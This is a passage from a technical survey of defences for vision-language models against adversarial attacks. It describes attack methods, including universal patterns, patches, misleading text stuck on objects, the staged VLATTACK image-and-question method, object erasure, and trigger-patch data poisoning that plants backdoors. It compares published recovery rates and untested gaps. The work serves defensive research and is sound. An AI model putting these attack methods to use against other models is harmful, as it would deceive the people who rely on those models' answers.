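If a repair lowers the failure rate from $s_1$ to $s_2$ on the same set of originally correct images, the recovered share is $1 - s_2/s_1$. On ALBEF, NRP with LanguageTool, the combination that Fang and colleagues recommend, has a recovered share of 68%. The averaging filter, which only blurs the image, does equally well on ALBEF. Neither repair helps the transformer version of CLIP, and NRP makes its results slightly worse. A repair's success on one vision-language model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another,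 even against the same attack.

DiffPure performs worst, although it removed most of the damage to LLaVA's captions in the tests by Fu and colleagues. On X-VLM, it raises the failure rate from 20.5% to 66.1%. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the loss of texture and other detail in denoising. The figures support this explanation, because the failure rate with DiffPure is between 64% and 82% on every model, however much damage the attack does alone. Most of these failures probably come from the purification rather than the attack. Applying DiffPure to clean images would confirm this, but the table does not include that test. The loss is surprisingly large, since DiffPure lowered LLaVA's CIDEr score by only 9.0 points on clean COCO photographs. Choosing among many similar captions may require finer detail than writing one.

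LanguageTool adds little to NRP. It lowers ALBEF's failure rate by 3.3 points and raises TCL's by 1.1. "Luckily" is an ordinary English word in a grammatical sentence, so a text corrector is unlikely to change it.

Retrained encoders have a theoretical advantage against universal attacks, because a per-image attacker with the same budget could choose the universal pattern too. An encoder's accuracy against a universal attack therefore can't be lower than its worst-case accuracy against per-image attacks at that budget. However, FARE is usually trained at 4/255, well below 12/255. Fang and colleagues found that C-PGC loses most of its effectiveness at 4/255, where the pattern is too faint to work on many different images. A test of FARE at 12/255 would be more useful than one at 4/255.

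### Patches and written text

An adversarial patch is a small region, such as a printed sticker, in which the attacker may choose any colours. Most of the repairs assume that every pixel changes only slightly, and a patch breaks that assumption. A patch of 22×22 pixels covers about 1% of a 224×224 image. If it changes each value inside it by half the colour range, the L2 norm of the change is about 19, three times that of an attack that changes every value in the image by 4/255.

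The papers introducing FARE, R-Adapt, DiffCAP and PDA do not appear to report tests against such a patch. DiffCAP would probably leave much of the patch intact, because light noise hides faint patterns but not large, strongly coloured shapes. Averaging over crops is more promising, since cropping out the patch removes the attack. But if the patch lies on the object, such a crop would lose the object too.

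Attacks that use misleading text need no optimisation. An attacker might stick a note with the word "toaster" on a mug, so that a model that can read answers "toaster" when asked what the object is. This attack also appears to be missing from those four papers. Denoising is unlikely to help, because many photographs naturally contain large, clear lettering.

Erasing text from the image would be the wrong repair, because some questions are about the text. If a mug carries a note reading "toaster", the right answer to "What does the note say?" is "toaster", and the right answer to "What is this object?" is "a mug". A defence that processes the image before the question is known has to keep both pieces of information, and the language model has to use the right one. A repair should therefore be tested on both kinds of question. FARE, for example, lowers LLaVA's clean TextVQA score by about a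 quarter. An encoder that reads text poorly might resist the note better, but it would fail on signs and labels.

### Changing the image and the question together

Yin, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *VLATTACK*, combined image and text changes for each example. Their attacker has a public pretrained model and wants to fool a version that someone else has fine-tuned on private data. The attacker can query that version but does not have its weights. The attack proceeds in three stages:

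1. It perturbs the image so that the features in every block of the public model differ as much as possible from the clean ones, then submits the result to the target.
2. If the answer does not change, it restores the clean image and tries BERT-Attack's word substitutions in the question.
3. If those fail too, it pairs the perturbed image with the most similar rewritten questions, and updates the perturbation for each new pair.

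The attack may change one word, and each rewritten question must have a sentence similarity of at least 0.95 to the original, a stricter limit than the 0.8 that Yeh and colleagues used. For example, one rewritten question is "What material is the table make of?" The pixel budget for question answering is 16/255. The table gives success rates on VQAv2 questions that each model originally answered correctly.

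| Model | Image only | Text only | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 65.2% | 17.2% | 78.1% |
| BLIP | 25.0% | 21.0% | 48.8% |
| UniTAB | 48.4% | 14.2% | 62.2% |
| OFA | 54.1% | 10.2% | 78.8% |

On OFA, the separate attacks on images and questions could together have succeeded on at most 64.3% of the questions, even if they never succeeded on the same one. The full attack, which changes both, succeeded on 78.8%. Only the full attack therefore succeeded on at least 14.5% of the questions, either because the two changes reinforce each other or because the full attack makes more attempts. A repair that passes separate tests on images and questions could likewise fail when both are changed.

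Yin and colleagues do not test any repairs, and no one appears to have tested the repairs discussed so far against their attack. The closest evidence is the test of NRP with LanguageTool against C-PGC, which also changes both the image and the text. C-PGC uses a fixed pattern and a fixed word, so it is easier to resist than an attack that adapts to each example.

Human ratings suggest that the success rates overstate the harm. Yin and colleagues showed crowd workers 650 answers that ViLT gave after the attack, with the original pictures and questions. By majority vote, the workers rated 287 answers (44%) definitely wrong and 307 (47%) definitely correct, and the other 56 were unclear. Automatic scoring for the same model and dataset marked 78% of answers as wrong. Many attacked answers evidently differed from the expected label but were still acceptable. A repair scored against those labels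 would get credit for reversing harmless changes.

### Erasing an object

The image attack of Yeh and colleagues erases an object that the explanation mentions but the question and answer do not. They choose it from the objects that COCO's annotations mark in the photograph:

$$S_{candidate} = S_E \cap (S_I \setminus S_{QA})$$

$S_I$, $S_{QA}$ and $S_E$ are the sets of objects in the image, the question and answer, and the explanation. The attack removes the most frequent object in the resulting set, and a diffusion model fills the gap. Before this, a word list maps everyday terms to COCO's 80 categories, so that "desk" counts as a dining table and "taxi" as a car. Without the list, the attack might remove an object that the question mentions under another name.

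The comparison uses two pixel attacks, DR and SSP, which disturb the image's features without using the answer. VQA-X has about 1,400 validation questions and A-OKVQA about 1,100. The correctness columns show scores for the model's responses, based on a scoring method designed for video chatbots.

| Attack | VQA-X accuracy | VQA-X correctness | A-OKVQA accuracy | A-OKVQA correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
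| DR | 74.1% | 2.79 | 36.8% | 2.22 |
| SSP | 72.6% | 2.72 | 38.7% | 2.26 |
| Object removal | 70.1% | 2.20 | 33.3% | 1.93 |

Object removal lowers accuracy by 2.5 to 5.4 points more than the pixel attacks do. Yeh and colleagues do not report accuracy on the unedited images, so the total drop in accuracy is unknown. They also did not test any repair against object removal.

The fall in explanation scores is hard to interpret, because the attack deliberately removes something that the explanation mentions. Yeh and colleagues write that a robust model should describe the modified image accurately. But if the model stops mentioning an erased object, as it should, its explanation becomes less like the human one and its score can drop. (The pond photograph is a puzzle here, since the human explanation printed with it mentions the nearby shoreline but no dog. VQA-X has several explanations for some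 questions, so another one may mention it.)

This makes the output before the attack a doubtful target for a repair. In the photograph of a man in modern clothes, the answer to "Is this an old photo?" should stay the same after the man disappears, but the explanation should change. The human annotator cited the man's clothes and the crisp, vibrant colours, and a good repair would cite only the colours.

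Sometimes even the original answer is wrong for the edited picture. For example, the question may be "Is this street busy?", with the answer "yes" and the explanation that there are many cars. Neither the question nor the answer mentions a car, so the rule allows the attack to remove the cars. The right answer may then be "no", but scoring against the dataset's label would count it as an error. Some of the measured accuracy loss could therefore come from correct answers. To measure recovery, researchers would need people to write new answers and explanations for the edited pictures, then score the repaired model against them.

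It is unclear how most of the repairs would help against this attack. Purification makes an image look more natural, but the edited photograph already looks natural. FARE trains an encoder to ignore faint changes, but a missing person is a large change that the encoder should detect. The model's real fault in the photo example was inventing a black-and-white picture, and a better repair would make it check its stated reason against the image.

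### Poisoned training data

A repair against poisoning has to change how the model learns or remove what it has learned. *Semantic Shield* changes the training. Vicuna, a language model, lists visible details for each caption, such as wheels, doors and headlights for a passenger bus. Training then penalises the image encoder for attending to regions that match none of these details. A trigger patch in a corner matches none of them, so the encoder is less likely to associate it with the attacker's caption.

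With 0.01% of the data poisoned, the undefended model ranked the attacker's caption first for 90.66% of COCO images with the trigger patch. The best version of the defence reduced this to 0.9%. On ordinary images, the defended model found the right picture among the first ten results in 74.22% of searches, compared with 74.99% for the undefended model. RoCLIP, a rival defence that alters the training images and captions, reduced the attack's success rate to 0.7% but found the right picture in only 58.74% of ordinary searches.

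These results show that the defence blocks the backdoor with little loss of ordinary performance relative to the poisoned model. They do not include a model trained on clean data, so they cannot show whether the defence restores performance to what it would have been without poisoning. The defence prevents damage during training and does not repair a finished model. Developers can fine-tune a finished model on clean image-caption pairs to weaken the backdoor, but part of it may remain.

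### Commercial and recent models

Customers of a commercial model cannot retrain its encoder or insert an anchor into its first layer, so they can only clean the image or change the text before submitting them. Xu and colleagues designed PDA for this situation, but their results on GPT-5, Claude and Gemini do not cover patches, written text or erased objects. The full method is also expensive on a paid service, because each original question requires 15 queries to the VLM and about 22 to the language model.

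The newest models named in these tests, GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL, came out in 2025. None of the studies appears to test a repair on a model released in 2026.

The table compares the main groups of repairs across types of attack. "Partly recovered" means that published results show partial recovery against at least one attacker, who often did not know about the repair. "Failed" means that the repair restored less than a fifth of the lost performance or reduced performance further. "Tested" means that a result exists, but the share recovered cannot be calculated because a baseline is missing. "Untested" means that none of these studies appears to report a result.

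| Attack | Retrained encoder | R-Adapt+ | Cleaning the image | Correcting the vector | Changing the question | Adding knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, up to 4/255 | Partly recovered | Partly recovered | Partly recovered | Partly recovered; TTC and ATAC failed against an informed attacker | Partly recovered | Untested |
| Pixels, 8/255 to 16/255 | Untested | Partly recovered | Partly recovered | Partly recovered with ReACT-CLIP; TTC failed | Partly recovered at 8/255 | Untested |
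| Universal pattern and word | Untested | Untested | NRP partly recovered four models and failed on CLIP; DiffPure failed on five of six | Untested | LanguageTool added little | Untested |
| Adversarial patch | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Misleading text in the image | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Image and question, fitted to each example | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
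| Reworded question | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Untested | Tested |
| Erased object | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Moved heatmap (X-Shift) | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Poisoned training data | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Tested, during training only |
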